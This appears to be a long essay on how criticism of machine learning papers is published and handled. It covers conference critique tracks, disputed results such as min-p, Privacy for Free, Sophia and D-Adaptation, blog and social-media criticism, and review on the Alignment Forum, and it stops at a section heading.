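A critic of a conference paper has no editor to send a comment to. To publish somewhere as prestigious as the original, the critic usually has to write a full research paper and submit it to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR like any other submission. By the earlier estimate, that takes at least eight months on average, and a rejection adds several more.

Reviewers judge a critique paper as they would a new method, by asking whether it is new and whether it matters. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose position paper asks conferences for a separate track for critiques, say that the usual obstacle is indifference. A reviewer who has never used the criticised method has little reason to care that it doesn't work. Less often, a reviewer or area chair has ties to the criticised work and opposes the paper. Andreas Kirsch, who wrote the OpenReview comment about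 Rho-1, sent a critical paper to TMLR because it explicitly invites reproducibility studies. He still had to argue hard with indifferent reviewers before TMLR accepted the paper.

Critics often talk to the original authors in public, for instance on the GitHub page for the code. Those exchanges can be evidence, but citing them in a paper under anonymous review reveals who the critic is.

Some critiques do well anyway. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent papers on deep reinforcement learning, some of them six years old, and found that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their inventors had claimed. NeurIPS accepted the paper and gave it an award. Reviewers could easily see why it mattered because it covered a whole field, but it's harder to persuade them to care about a mistake in one paper.

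### Condensed data and a mismatched baseline

*Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022), the ICML prize-winner mentioned earlier, proposes protecting people's data by condensing a large training set T of n images into a small synthetic set S of m images. A model trained on S should do nearly as well as one trained on T. The paper focuses on distribution matching (DM), which adjusts the synthetic images until their average features match those of the real ones.

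To measure privacy, they used a membership inference attack, in which an attacker examines a trained model and guesses whether a particular image was in T. If half the candidate images were in T, guessing at random gets 50% right, so the score is

advantage = 2 × (accuracy − 50%)

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the attack's advantage was only 1.06% (±1.20) against a model trained on DM images that had started as random noise. It was 92.8% against a naive baseline, a model trained on a random 1% of the real images.

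Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, pointed out that these numbers come from different tests. For DM, the attacker had to distinguish all of T from an equal number of outside images. For the baseline, the attacker had to distinguish only the 1% of T that the model had trained on from an equal number of images that it hadn't. The baseline test is easy because models tend to memorise small training sets.

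Suppose there are 50,000 images, 25,000 of them in T, and the baseline trains on 250. Even an attacker who recognises all 250 learns nothing about the other 24,750 members, because the model never saw them. The attacker's best strategy is to label those 250 as members and all other images as non-members, which is right for 25,250 images, or 50.5%, an advantage of 1%. Carlini and colleagues put the ceiling at 2%, which would fit a baseline trained on 500 images. When they reran the baseline on the full set, they measured 1.6%, statistically indistinguishable from DM's 1.06%.

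Dong and colleagues had disclosed the difference. They reported the two figures in separate tables and wrote beside the baseline that they had varied the attack setting. They also tested DM under the baseline's conditions, starting from real images instead of noise. DM leaked less than the baseline on CIFAR-10 (64.2% against 92.8%) and on a set of celebrity faces, but much more on pictures of clothing (83.7% against 21.0%).

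The DM model was also less accurate, classifying 59% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while the best ordinary models exceed 96%. Other researchers had already reached 64% and 66% with DP-SGD, the standard method for private training, which limits the influence of each example and adds noise. DP-SGD guarantees differential privacy, which means that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. For those two models ε was 2, a factor of about 7, and the attack's advantage was below 0.8%.

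Carlini and colleagues also trained a DP-SGD model with DM's own architecture. It classified 61% of images correctly, with an attack advantage of 2.8% (±0.8) at ε = 8. They describe that advantage as within the margin of error of DM's, which is a bit generous. The privacy guarantee is also weak, since e⁸ is nearly 3,000, so the 64% and 66% models are better evidence.

Dong and colleagues had also reported an empirical ε of 2.30, the logarithm of the ratio of the attack's true positive rate to its false positive rate. An attack can show only that privacy is at least that bad, and an average can hide people with no privacy. Suppose an attacker can always identify the membership of one person in ten and guesses randomly about everyone else. The true positive rate is 55% and the false positive rate is 45%, so ε is 0.2, which suggests strong privacy. Carlini and colleagues built a bad case for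 DM by making two versions of CIFAR-10 that differed by a single image, so that one class had one image in the first version and two in the second. An attacker who saw a model trained through DM could always tell which version it came from.

### A proof that assumed privacy

Dong and colleagues also offered a theorem that removing one image from T, if that image was not used to start the synthetic set, changes the probability distribution of the trained model by a KL divergence of order m/n. With one synthetic image for every hundred real ones, the change should be small.

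The proof needs a formula for how likely training is to produce each possible model. Dong and colleagues assumed that the probability of ending up with model θ after training on a dataset is proportional to

exp(−total loss of θ on the dataset)

Suppose the loss on a single example can vary by at most Δ. Replacing one example changes the total loss by at most Δ, which changes the exponential by a factor of at most e^Δ. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 also changes by at most e^Δ. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example,

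P(θ | D) / P(θ | D′) ≤ e^Δ × e^Δ = e^(2Δ)

This is differential privacy with ε = 2Δ, by a well-known result about the exponential mechanism that holds for any training set, condensed or not. Anyone who accepts the assumption must therefore also accept that training on the raw images is private, so there is no need to condense them.

The assumption gives a fixed ε, whereas the theorem's bound shrinks as m/n does, so the theorem is not simply a weaker copy of the assumption. But this bound depends on the assumed randomness in training. If training were deterministic, two slightly different synthetic sets would normally produce two different models every time, and the KL divergence between them would be infinite however small m/n was.

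Dong and colleagues justified the assumption by pointing out that the training algorithm and the hardware introduce randomness, but that randomness need not follow this formula. The formula came from an earlier paper that used it to design attacks. A wrong assumption does little harm in designing an attack, because running the attack shows whether it works, but a privacy guarantee based on a wrong assumption can leave people's data exposed.

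The main proof also covers only a simplified DM that compares linear features. In that case, Carlini and colleagues note, the method reduces to

synthetic image = starting image − average of the starting images + average of T

If the real images have an average brightness of 5 at some pixel and two starting images have 4 and 7, DM shifts them to 3.5 and 6.5. When the starting images are a random sample of the real images, the two averages are nearly equal, so DM returns almost the same images. When they are noise, it returns noise with a different average. In neither case would training on DM's output give a noticeably better model than training on the starting images. Dong and colleagues argued that their results also hold for nonlinear features, but the critics' main objection, that the proof assumes privacy, applies there too.

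Carlini and colleagues posted their note on arXiv about four months after the preprint, when ICML had already given out the award. A reviewer with the right background could have found the flaw in the proof by reading the paper, but someone had to rerun the experiment to get the 1.6% figure.

### Min-p and its missing ratings

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, introduced min-p, a rule for choosing the next token when a language model writes. The model gives each possible token a probability. A setting called temperature flattens these probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the text more varied and eventually incoherent. Top-p, a common remedy, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p and drops the rest. At high temperatures it can still keep many bad ones. Min-p instead drops every token whose probability is below

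threshold = p_base × probability of the most likely token

One of their examples is a sentence about rainbows that should end with "light". At temperature 3, "light" has a probability of 34.4%, "sunlight" 8.1% and "water" 3.4%. With p_base = 0.1, the threshold is 3.44%, so min-p narrowly excludes "water". In a fight scene where many words could come next, the most likely word has a probability of only 11.9%, so the threshold falls to 1.19% and min-p keeps many more words.

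The min-p paper was selected for an oral presentation at ICLR 2025 because it had the 18th-highest review scores. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, later concluded that none of its four kinds of evidence supported its claims. Schaeffer (2025) recalls in a blog post with the same title that the critique began with a Stanford student who liked min-p and spent three months trying to improve it. The student came to think he could make any sampler win by choosing which results to present.

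The critics started with the human ratings. Nguyen and colleagues had asked 54 people to score stories from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity, and had reported that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p". Their posted data also contained ratings for plain sampling, with no tokens removed. These made up a third of all the scores, and the paper had not mentioned them. Nguyen and colleagues added them after the critics asked. At temperature 1 the averages were:

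| Setting and rating | Plain sampling | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversity: quality | 7.55 | 5.96 | 7.06 |
| Low diversity: diversity | 7.08 | 2.40 | 5.83 |
| High diversity: quality | 7.96 | 7.67 | 8.02 |
| High diversity: diversity | 7.66 | 7.04 | 7.74 |

Nguyen and colleagues had combined all the settings in a single statistical test. In the low-diversity setting, top-p used p = 0.1, which often leaves only the most likely token, so the three stories came out nearly alike. Averaged over the three temperatures, min-p led top-p by 3.2 points in the low-diversity setting and 0.4 in the high-diversity one. About 90% of the combined advantage therefore came from the low-diversity setting, which Nguyen and colleagues later called experimental.

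For the high setting, the critics ran 12 tests, comparing min-p with plain sampling and with top-p on both ratings at three temperatures. Five gave p-values below 0.05. Because some of the 12 could pass by luck, the critics applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests. Only the quality comparison between min-p and plain sampling at temperature 3 fell below the new cutoff of 0.0042.

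This undermines the claim that min-p is consistently better, but it doesn't show that the samplers are equally good. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, by about a third of a point, and a Bonferroni correction makes small real differences hard to detect. The tests also leave out a source of noise. Plain sampling has no diversity setting, so its low and high rows in the table come from the same method at the same temperature. Its scores still differ by 0.41 and 0.58, far more than min-p's lead over it in the high setting. Raters saw only three stories per setting, a limitation Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge.

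### What counts as a fair comparison

The dispute over benchmarks depends more on which question is asked. Nguyen and colleagues compared samplers at fixed temperatures. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model at temperature 1.5 solved 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. At temperature 0.7, top-p was slightly ahead, 36.1% to 35.2%.

Schaeffer and colleagues compared the samplers at their best settings, giving each the same amount of tuning. Unequal tuning matters because the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. If every setting were equally good, the best of two scores would average 0.56 standard deviations above the true value, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of twenty 1.87. In a separate comparison, where a language model judged creative writing, min-p had received roughly twice as many tries as top-p and ten times as many as plain sampling.

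The critics tested nine models, each in a base and an instruction-trained version, with 31 temperatures, up to six settings per sampler and three random seeds. These roughly 32,000 runs, together with a repeat, took about 6,000 GPU-hours, or 250 days on one GPU. For 15 of the 18 models the sampler made little difference, and for the other three top-p did better. Nguyen and colleagues then pointed out that the critics had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. The critics had copied it from Nguyen and colleagues' own notebook, but they reran everything in the standard format, and this time min-p did better on two models.

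The sweep shows that min-p does not raise the top score on GSM8K. It's weaker evidence about high temperatures, because most models do best at low temperatures, where the samplers barely differ. Nguyen and colleagues defend fixed temperatures because they say people use these models that way. They also plot accuracy against diversity for 20 settings of each sampler, and min-p comes out ahead. The critics did not measure diversity in their sweep. They concede that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, but say that all the samplers do worse there.

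On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, min-p scored 24.6% at temperature 3 while top-p scored 0.5%. Min-p probably kept the text readable enough to contain an answer, but random guessing would score 25%, so the result doesn't show that the model could still reason.

### How the min-p authors replied

Nguyen and colleagues met the critics and revised the paper. The critics had found more people preferring plain sampling than min-p, and the paper now says that raters' written comments "provided varied perspectives". In the creative-writing comparison, the original paper had reported the better of two scores for min-p but the worse of two for top-p. The revised table gives top-p's better score, 50.43% instead of 50.07%, against 52.01% for min-p. Nguyen and colleagues also ran a second human study with new software, settings and stories, which they say reinforced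 their findings. The critics reply that min-p led only in conditions where all the samplers scored lower than elsewhere.

The reviewed paper claimed that 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p and that they had 1.1 million stars in total. Three of the four reviewers and the area chair praised its adoption. The critics added up the stars of eight leading language-model projects and got 453,000. When the critics asked about the method, Nguyen and colleagues said they had searched GitHub for "min-p", which also finds many unrelated projects. Nguyen and colleagues withdrew both numbers. Their revised version cites the stars of large frameworks that include min-p, which indicate how many people could use it rather than how many do.

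Several of these changes went into the final ICLR version after review ended. Schaeffer objects that no reviewer checked the changes and that the authors' public comment on OpenReview described them incompletely. The complaint about the process is fair, but the alternative was to leave known errors in the paper. According to Schaeffer (2026), the critics contacted the ICLR program chairs, who told them to post a comment on OpenReview.

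The main conclusion didn't change. In March 2026, the abstract of *Turning Up the Heat* on ICLR's website still included the claim that human evaluations show a clear preference for min-p, although the original ratings support at most a small preference.

### Wrong results and contested assumptions

Some disputes are about a wrong number, such as a baseline reported as 92.8% that should be 1.6%, which anyone with the code and a GPU can check. Others are about how a result came about or how far it applies.

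Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal reaches points arranged in a triangular lattice, and they seem to help it keep track of its position. A 2018 *Nature* paper and two NeurIPS spotlight papers reported that similar patterns emerge in artificial networks trained to work out their position from their own movements. In a 2022 NeurIPS paper, Schaeffer and co-authors argued that the patterns were real but came from the researchers' design choices, not from training on this task. Other researchers can test this claim by changing those choices and checking whether the patterns still appear.

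The model-collapse dispute is different because both sides' calculations can be right. Suppose a model does nothing but estimate an average from n data points with variance σ², then generates n new points for its successor. If each generation sees only its predecessor's output, it adds a new error of the same size every time, and after k generations the error variance is kσ²/n. If the new points join a growing pool that still contains the original data, the k-th new error is divided by k before it enters the estimate. The variance is then

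(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times σ²/n. After ten generations the error variance is 10 times the original in one case and 1.55 times in the other. Dey and Donoho, two of the critics, put π²/6 in the title of their paper. Rerunning either calculation won't settle the dispute, which is about whether AI developers will keep the old data. Reviewers have to judge how realistic each assumption is.

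Sometimes a critic can't refute a claim because it is too vague. In 2020 Carlini criticized InstaHide, a method for hiding training images, because its inventors called it private without defining what that meant.

### The proposed track

In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a "Refutations and Critiques" track. They chose that name over "Reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still mislead, as they think the model-collapse papers did. Their precedent is the datasets and benchmarks track, which NeurIPS created in 2021 because the main track offered too little incentive for that work and had unsuitable standards for judging it.

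Reviewers would accept a critique if it met four criteria:

- Its experiments or arguments are correct, and reviewers can check the evidence.
- It addresses something central to the original, such as a main claim or method.
- It is constructive, keeps a professional tone and discusses the research instead of the people.
- It changes what the field believes, with more credit when the criticised work is influential.

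Reviewers would also check that the criticised authors knew about the objections and had a proper chance to answer, much as journals do with comments. Those authors might join the review itself, over several rounds. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend a pilot first. They leave open how much weight the criticised authors' opinion should have and what happens if those authors don't reply.

They also want conferences to link each accepted critique to the paper it criticises, as publishers do with errata. A conference could add such links to its own proceedings fairly easily. But if NeurIPS published a critique of an ICLR paper, such as the one on min-p, ICLR would have to add the link.

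The proposal for a critique track cites five disputes to show the need for one, and three of them involve critiques by members of the group that wrote it, including Schaeffer's on grid cells. The group also wrote the min-p critique that the proposal includes as a sample submission. Its members would benefit from a prestigious place to publish such work, though that doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

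### Would it work?

Critics of the idea worry that it would attract petty or hostile submissions. The requirement to be constructive is meant to prevent this, and the min-p critique is a useful test of that requirement. The analysis is careful and the code is public, but the title accuses Nguyen and colleagues of exaggerating, and the text calls their adoption figures "preposterous". Reviewers applying the proposed criteria should probably have asked for changes. The exchange seems to have been civil. The two sides met twice, and Nguyen and colleagues thank Schaeffer and Kazdan for constructive discussions.

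The preference for influential targets could also leave errors uncorrected in obscure papers that a few groups rely on. Critics would get the most credit for attacking famous papers, which already attract the most scrutiny.

Refutations can be wrong too, as the revised figures for "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" showed. The min-p critique also has small errors. It reports that min-p did better on 2 of 12 models, although it tested 18, and its abstract gives 49,000 repositories where the paper it quotes had 54,000. Neither error affects the conclusion. Its use of the wrong prompt format could have mattered more. The criticised authors noticed that mistake, which is decent evidence for giving them a role in review.

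Expert reviewers would help, but the new track would draw on the same overworked reviewers as the main track. In the NeurIPS experiments, two committees reviewing the same papers disagreed about many of them. If a committee rejected a correct critique, the original authors could cite the rejection as proof that they were right.

The strongest objection to a separate track for critiques is that the main tracks already accept good ones, including Agarwal and colleagues' and the grid-cell paper. Schaeffer and colleagues answer with anecdotes about indifferent reviewers. Settling the question would require comparing acceptance rates for critiques and ordinary papers of similar quality, and the position paper has no such figures. Even if the rates were equal, the main tracks have no special role for the criticised authors and don't link critiques to the original papers. Conferences could add both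 without creating a separate track.

A panel at NeurIPS 2025 discussed the proposal, together with position papers on AI-generated surveys and AI policy, according to NeurIPS's *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*. A blog post, *The illusion of peer review*, suggests a more drastic rule: before submitting a paper, researchers would have to reproduce one that is under review elsewhere. The reproduction would appear alongside the original or in a track for critiques. This would lead to far more checking than volunteers do now. But as readers of the post objected, many groups lack the computing power or the time between deadlines. Someone with one GPU could not have repeated the min-p sweep in a review period.

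### Reproducibility venues

Some venues already do part of this work. Joelle Pineau and colleagues ran a reproducibility challenge for ICLR 2018 papers and repeated it the next year. It grew into the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, with its own in-person conference. Participants pick a published paper and test whether its claims hold up. That would suit the GSM8K half of the min-p critique, or the rerun of the privacy baseline. It's a poor fit for the model-collapse critique, because the dispute there is not over the original experiments.

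TMLR awards good reproducibility studies a certification. Its reviewers care mainly about evidence, so a critic has less need to show novelty, but Kirsch's experience suggests that it can still be hard to interest reviewers in a critique.

The ML Retrospectives workshops, held at ICML and NeurIPS in 2020, invited researchers to correct their own earlier papers. They also accepted papers about conflicting claims, poor practice in an area, or changes in what a field believes. Authors know better than anyone where their experiments were weak, so self-correction could reveal errors that no outsider would find. But it is voluntary, and an author whose paper has won a prize has little to gain from it.

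Critics have even less reason to come forward. Schaeffer writes that he began his research career by failing to reproduce the grid-cell results, and that people called him incompetent and lazy before his adviser removed him from the lab. After NeurIPS published his refutation, more than a dozen researchers told him privately that they had failed to reproduce the same work.

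## Criticism on blogs and social media

A blog post or a thread on X (called Twitter until 2023) needs no reviewer and has no deadline, so the researchers who told Schaeffer privately about their failed reproductions could have made them public the same day. Vitaly Feldman, one of the three critics of *Privacy for Free*, posted his objection to its proof on Twitter in July 2022, about two months before the group put its note on arXiv.

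### What a post can do

A blogger can publish a finding that no conference would accept as a paper, such as one failed run of somebody's code, and include the code and settings so that readers can try it themselves. Andreas Kirsch, who commented on Rho-1 on OpenReview and submitted a reproduction study to TMLR, also used his blog in 2022 to publish a full review of a paper on choosing between Bayesian models.

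Bloggers can also fix their own mistakes in minutes. But unlike arXiv, a blog usually keeps no public record of earlier versions, so readers can't tell what changed unless the writer adds a note.

A single failed run is weak evidence against a method. If a method works in 19 of every 20 attempts and 100 people each try it once, about five will fail, and those five have the most reason to post. Someone who reads only their posts will think the method is broken. Posting the code lets others check whether the failure happens every time.

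Posts need no independent review before they appear, and the writer, unlike a critic writing to *Nature*, has no duty to contact the criticised authors or publish their reply. The page lasts only as long as its owner keeps it up. Its first readers are likely to be people who already follow the writer.

### D-Adaptation and the ICML 2023 award

The learning rate sets the size of an optimizer's steps. The simplest method, gradient descent, always steps downhill. For a convex function (roughly, a bowl with no false bottoms) whose slope never exceeds G, a standard result limits the error after n steps with learning rate γ:

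error ≤ D²/(2γn) + γG²/2

D is the distance from the starting point to the solution. The best learning rate is D/(G√n), which gives an error of at most DG/√n. With a learning rate ten times too large or too small, this bound is about five times larger. Nobody knows D in advance, so people usually try a range of learning rates and keep the best.

In *Learning-Rate-Free Learning by D-Adaptation*, Defazio and Mishchenko (2023) presented a method that starts from a low estimate of D and raises it during the run. They described it as the first parameter-free method (one that doesn't require knowing D) to reach the optimal rate for these functions without an extra logarithmic factor.

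*Learning-Rate-Free Learning by D-Adaptation* appeared as a preprint in January 2023. In July it was one of six papers to win an outstanding paper award at ICML, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2023 outstanding paper award winners* (2023). Francesco Orabona, a specialist in parameter-free methods, responded in August with a blog post called "Yet another ICML award fiasco". According to a summary by Schaeffer and colleagues, who include Orabona, he claimed that other researchers had established the core contribution eight years earlier and that stronger guarantees already existed for similar algorithms.

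Part of the disagreement may be about what makes a guarantee strong. The prize paper's guarantee has no logarithmic factor, but it applies only once n is large enough. For someone who stops after 10,000 steps, an older guarantee with a small extra factor could be more useful if it holds at every n. Either way, the prize paper was not first if Orabona is right that its main result was already eight years old. An expert could probably check this by comparing the theorems. The objection is only about credit, so the method could still save people from tuning learning rates even if it wasn't new.

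There is no sign that ICML ruled on the objection. According to ICML, its five-person award committee chose papers for their "excellent clarity, insight, creativity, and potential for lasting impact", criteria that don't require a search of the older literature. ICML still listed the paper among its winners in April 2026, and the abstract in the proceedings still includes the claim to be first.

### Sophia and its baseline

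Jordan's complaint about a badly tuned rival concerned an optimizer called Sophia. *Sophia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared it with AdamW, the standard choice for training language models. AdamW scales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. Sophia scales the step by an estimate of curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends in that direction, and caps it in case the estimate is wrong. Liu and colleagues reported that Sophia reached the same loss as AdamW in half the steps and half the time, on models of 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

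The preprint dates from May 2023. In June 2024, Keller Jordan wrote on Twitter that the AdamW baseline was badly tuned. In February 2025, he said the field wouldn't value a paper about it.

A slow baseline makes any rival look better:

measured speedup = true speedup × slowdown of the baseline

If bad settings make AdamW take twice as long as it should, an optimizer that only matches well-tuned AdamW will seem twice as fast.

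Three of Sophia's five authors later tested this. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately, changing one setting at a time until no change improved the result. To measure a speedup, they divided the amount of data AdamW would need to reach a rival's loss by the amount the rival had used.

On a model of about 100 million parameters, adjusting only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast as it was with the recipe used in the Sophia paper and several later ones. Sophia gave no significant speedup on models with fewer than 500 million parameters. The best of the other optimizers gave a speedup of about 1.4 times, which fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

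Wen and colleagues partly defend the original experiment. Liu and colleagues had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, and good shuffling is crucial for training at high learning rates. The best rate they found was therefore no more than 0.0006. With full shuffling, the best rate for the smallest model was 0.008, at least 13 times higher, although the data and the model design had also changed. Jordan was right that the baseline was too weak, but the main cause may have been faulty data loading rather than careless tuning.

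The new finding about Sophia covers only models under 500 million parameters, so it doesn't settle the question for larger ones. Liu and colleagues had claimed the same twofold speedup at 770 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and the abstract in ICLR's proceedings still includes that claim.

Jordan's thread also did not stop other researchers from using weak baselines. Wen and colleagues name four more optimizer papers, all dated 2025, that reported twofold speedups over a baseline like Sophia's. The developers of one of them, MARS, had noted in their first arXiv version that AdamW did much better with a higher learning rate.

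Conferences do accept broad comparisons of optimizers, though Jordan thought nobody would value a paper on the subject. ICLR published *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models* (Zhao, Morwani and colleagues, 2025), which tested Sophia alongside Adam and several others. According to Wen and colleagues, none of the alternatives converged faster than AdamW. Kaddour and colleagues had reported in 2023 that well-tuned AdamW stays competitive with Sophia and other methods on two older types of language model. But a broad comparison takes hundreds of training runs, and a short note about one bad baseline would be much harder to publish. Jordan could reasonably think that writing it up wasn't worth his time.

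He also had a competing interest, because he introduced his own optimizer, Muon, later in 2024. It came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public race to train a small language model. Wen and colleagues' results support the 1.3-times speedup over AdamW that Muon showed in the race, at least for small models. Wen and colleagues are more sceptical of the twofold speedup that the developers of the Kimi models later reported, because that comparison used a notably low learning rate for AdamW. A race with public code gives some protection against poorly tuned baselines, since anyone can enter a better-tuned version.

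### Baselines in reinforcement learning papers

In reinforcement learning for language models, a model attempts many problems and receives a reward, usually for correct answers. Researchers report the gain, which is the model's score after training minus its score before. In 2025 Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Ameya Prabhu published a blog post, "Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims". They found that some papers gave the wrong score for the model before training.

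Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems before training, but the paper reports 45%. If the trained model solves 62%, the paper will report a gain of 17 percentage points when the real gain is 2, even if the trained model's score is accurate.

A baseline can be low even when nobody has made a mistake. The same model can score differently depending on how the prompt presents the question, as the min-p critics learned when they used the wrong format. If training mainly teaches a model to put its answer where the scoring program looks for it, the score rises without the model getting better at solving problems. A paper can then report the scores before and after training accurately and still wrongly conclude that the model's reasoning improved.

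This type of error suits a blog post because checking it takes little compute. A critic of Sophia has to train models from scratch, but someone who doubts a reported starting score only has to run an existing model on a test. If the model is public, that may take a few hours on one GPU. The post was out by the middle of 2025, and its title describes the criticised claims as recent, so the correction probably came a few months after them.

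Chandak and his co-authors published on Notion, a commercial service for notes and documents. Notion works well for a quick post with tables, but no library or conference is responsible for keeping the page online.

### InstaHide and the missing definition

InstaHide, which ICML published in July 2020, is meant to let people train a model on private images without revealing them. It blends each image with several others and randomly flips the signs of the pixel values. In November, a group including Nicholas Carlini posted a paper on whether this kind of encoding can keep data private. In December, Carlini published a blog post called "InstaHide disappointingly wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd place".

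His main objection was that InstaHide did not define "private". He argued that an attack has to break some definition, so without one nobody could ever write a paper that broke InstaHide.

Differential privacy provides what he thought was missing, a claim precise enough to refute. If a developer claims ε = 2 for a training method, then no attack on one person's data can have a true positive rate more than e² (about 7.4) times its false positive rate, apart from a small allowance in some versions of the definition. A critic who reliably measures a ratio of 20 has refuted the claim. With InstaHide, if a critic recovered a blurred outline of a face, its inventors could reply that they had never promised to hide outlines.

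Carlini overstates this a little, since clear copies of the private images would persuade almost anyone that the method had failed. But he is right about the harder cases, where an attacker learns something and nobody has specified how much leakage counts as failure. This kind of criticism is also hard to publish as a conference paper, because there is no experiment to report.

### How long the four criticisms took

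| Claim | First public | Criticism | Delay | What happened to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Adaptation is the first method of its kind | January 2023 | August 2023 | 7 months | Award and abstract still stand |
| Sophia is twice as fast as AdamW | May 2023 | June 2024 | 13 months | Abstract still stands, but three of its authors found no significant speedup on small models |
| Reinforcement learning gains in several papers | "Recent" in mid-2025 | By mid-2025 | Probably a few months | No documented change |
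| InstaHide keeps images private | July 2020 | December 2020 | 5 months | No documented change |

None of these criticisms is known to have appeared within days of the original claim, although a post can go up that quickly. Most of the delay came before the critic started writing, because someone first had to notice the problem and care about it. In two cases a prize seems to have prompted the criticism. The preprint Orabona criticized had been public for half a year when ICML gave it the award, and he posted within about five weeks of that. Publishing online still saved time, since by the earlier estimate publishing at one of the three big conferences would have added about eight months on average.

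Schaeffer and colleagues cite all four criticisms but don't mention a reply from any of the criticised authors. The closest thing to a reply is Wen and colleagues' study, which came 15 months after Jordan's thread. The other authors may have answered on X or in a comment section. A journal would have printed their answers next to the criticism, but a reader would have to search for them.

### Followers and evidence

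Schaeffer and colleagues call criticism on blogs and social media "digital frontier justice". They say a writer's reach can count for more than the evidence in social media debates. Arguments often turn into personal attacks, and researchers who don't use the platform can't take part. An unchecked accusation can damage the reputation of someone whose work is sound. Schaeffer and colleagues think early-career researchers suffer most, because they have the least experience judging which side is right and may spend months building on a bad result.

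The model-collapse dispute supports the point about personal attacks, since nobody had to check Dohmatob's accusation against Schaeffer on X before it spread.

A writer's following matters more when the claim is hard to check. Anyone with a GPU can rerun a public model and see whether a starting score is right, so it makes little difference who posted the complaint. But few people can afford to tune an optimizer across several model sizes, and few know the literature on parameter-free methods well enough to judge Orabona's objection. Everyone else has to decide whom to trust, and a well-known name or a confident tone can count for more than it should.

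The main argument for informal criticism is that the errors it identifies would often go unreported otherwise. Jordan did not write a paper about Sophia, so his finding might have stayed private without Twitter. Schaeffer and colleagues also depend on informal sources in their position paper. They concede that some of their examples are blog posts, threads or preprints and that this limits their authority, but they say that conferences offer no clear place for such work.

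Both arguments have merit, because a post is a good way to raise a problem but a poor way to settle one. Readers who can check the problem themselves don't need a referee. But for months, anyone who wanted to know whether Sophia was faster had to weigh Jordan's word against a peer-reviewed paper, and the careful tests came from people who were willing to train many models. Critics could make their posts more useful by including the code, stating exactly which claim they dispute, and linking to any reply.

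### The ICLR Blogposts Track

ICLR has tried to combine the blog format with peer review. Its Blogposts Track, which had its fourth edition in 2025, takes submissions through OpenReview and publishes accepted posts on a dedicated website, arranged by year. These posts have passed outside review and have more stable addresses than Notion pages.

The track does publish criticism. In a 2025 post, Pratyush Maini and Anshuman Suri re-examined a best paper from EMNLP 2024, a large conference on language processing, and asked whether its method for membership inference holds up. EMNLP took place in November 2024 and ICLR in April 2025, so the reviewed criticism appeared within about six months. The paper had won its award at another conference, so ICLR had no award of its own to defend.

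Other posts from that year criticise common practice instead of a single paper. One is Javier Rando's "Do not write that jailbreak paper" (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training). In another, Desi Ivanova and colleagues ask for more rigorous evaluations of language models. Arguments like these could be hard to publish in a main conference track, where reviewers expect new results.

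Review slows publication. The track has one edition a year, so a critic waits about six months on average for the next submission deadline, and then for the reviews. Someone who finds a wrong baseline in a new paper can't use the track to warn people that week, but they can post the finding on their own site and submit a fuller version after the criticised authors have had a chance to answer.

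## Comments, votes and yearly reviews on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong

On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, critics can write directly under the claim they are criticising, whereas readers of the original may not come across criticism posted on X or Notion.

### Two sites with one database

LessWrong is a discussion site for reasoning, science, AI and many other subjects. Its developers launched the Alignment Forum on 29 October 2018 for technical work on alignment (making advanced AI systems act as people intend), replacing the Agent Foundations Forum, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*.

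The two sites share code and a database. Everything posted on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong, but writing on LessWrong appears on the Forum only if somebody approves it. In 2021, the Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* put the membership at 50 to 100 people, who could post and comment without review and promote other people's writing from LessWrong. Anyone else could submit posts and comments, which appeared on LessWrong immediately, and staff decided within three days whether to add them to the Forum.

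This filter can hide a correction. If a non-member finds an error in a Forum post and comments on LessWrong, people who read only the Forum won't see the comment unless somebody approves it.

The AI Alignment Forum's founders wrote in their 2018 launch announcement that two decades earlier they might have invested in a journal or a conference, but that an online forum could offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

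Forum review is fast, since a comment can appear within minutes of a post. The claim that it is also more comprehensive is harder to defend. A forum lets more people take part, and discussion can continue after a committee would have made its decision. But a journal editor has to find someone to read each paper that goes out for review, and nobody on the Alignment Forum has that job. By late 2021, researchers had written about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments there, an average of 4.5 comments per post, but these figures don't show how many of the comments checked a post's claims.

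The founders of a planned Alignment journal call feedback on forums and other informal venues "extremely uneven" and say that only the most popular work gets deep expert review. They have an interest in saying so, but some unevenness is inevitable because people choose what to comment on.

The Alignment Forum was still in use in 2026, although its FAQ is out of date and one of the site's developers has admitted to neglecting it. One post now has a notice, added in or after August 2026, about a proof that had failed the year before.

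### A theorem that lasted eight weeks

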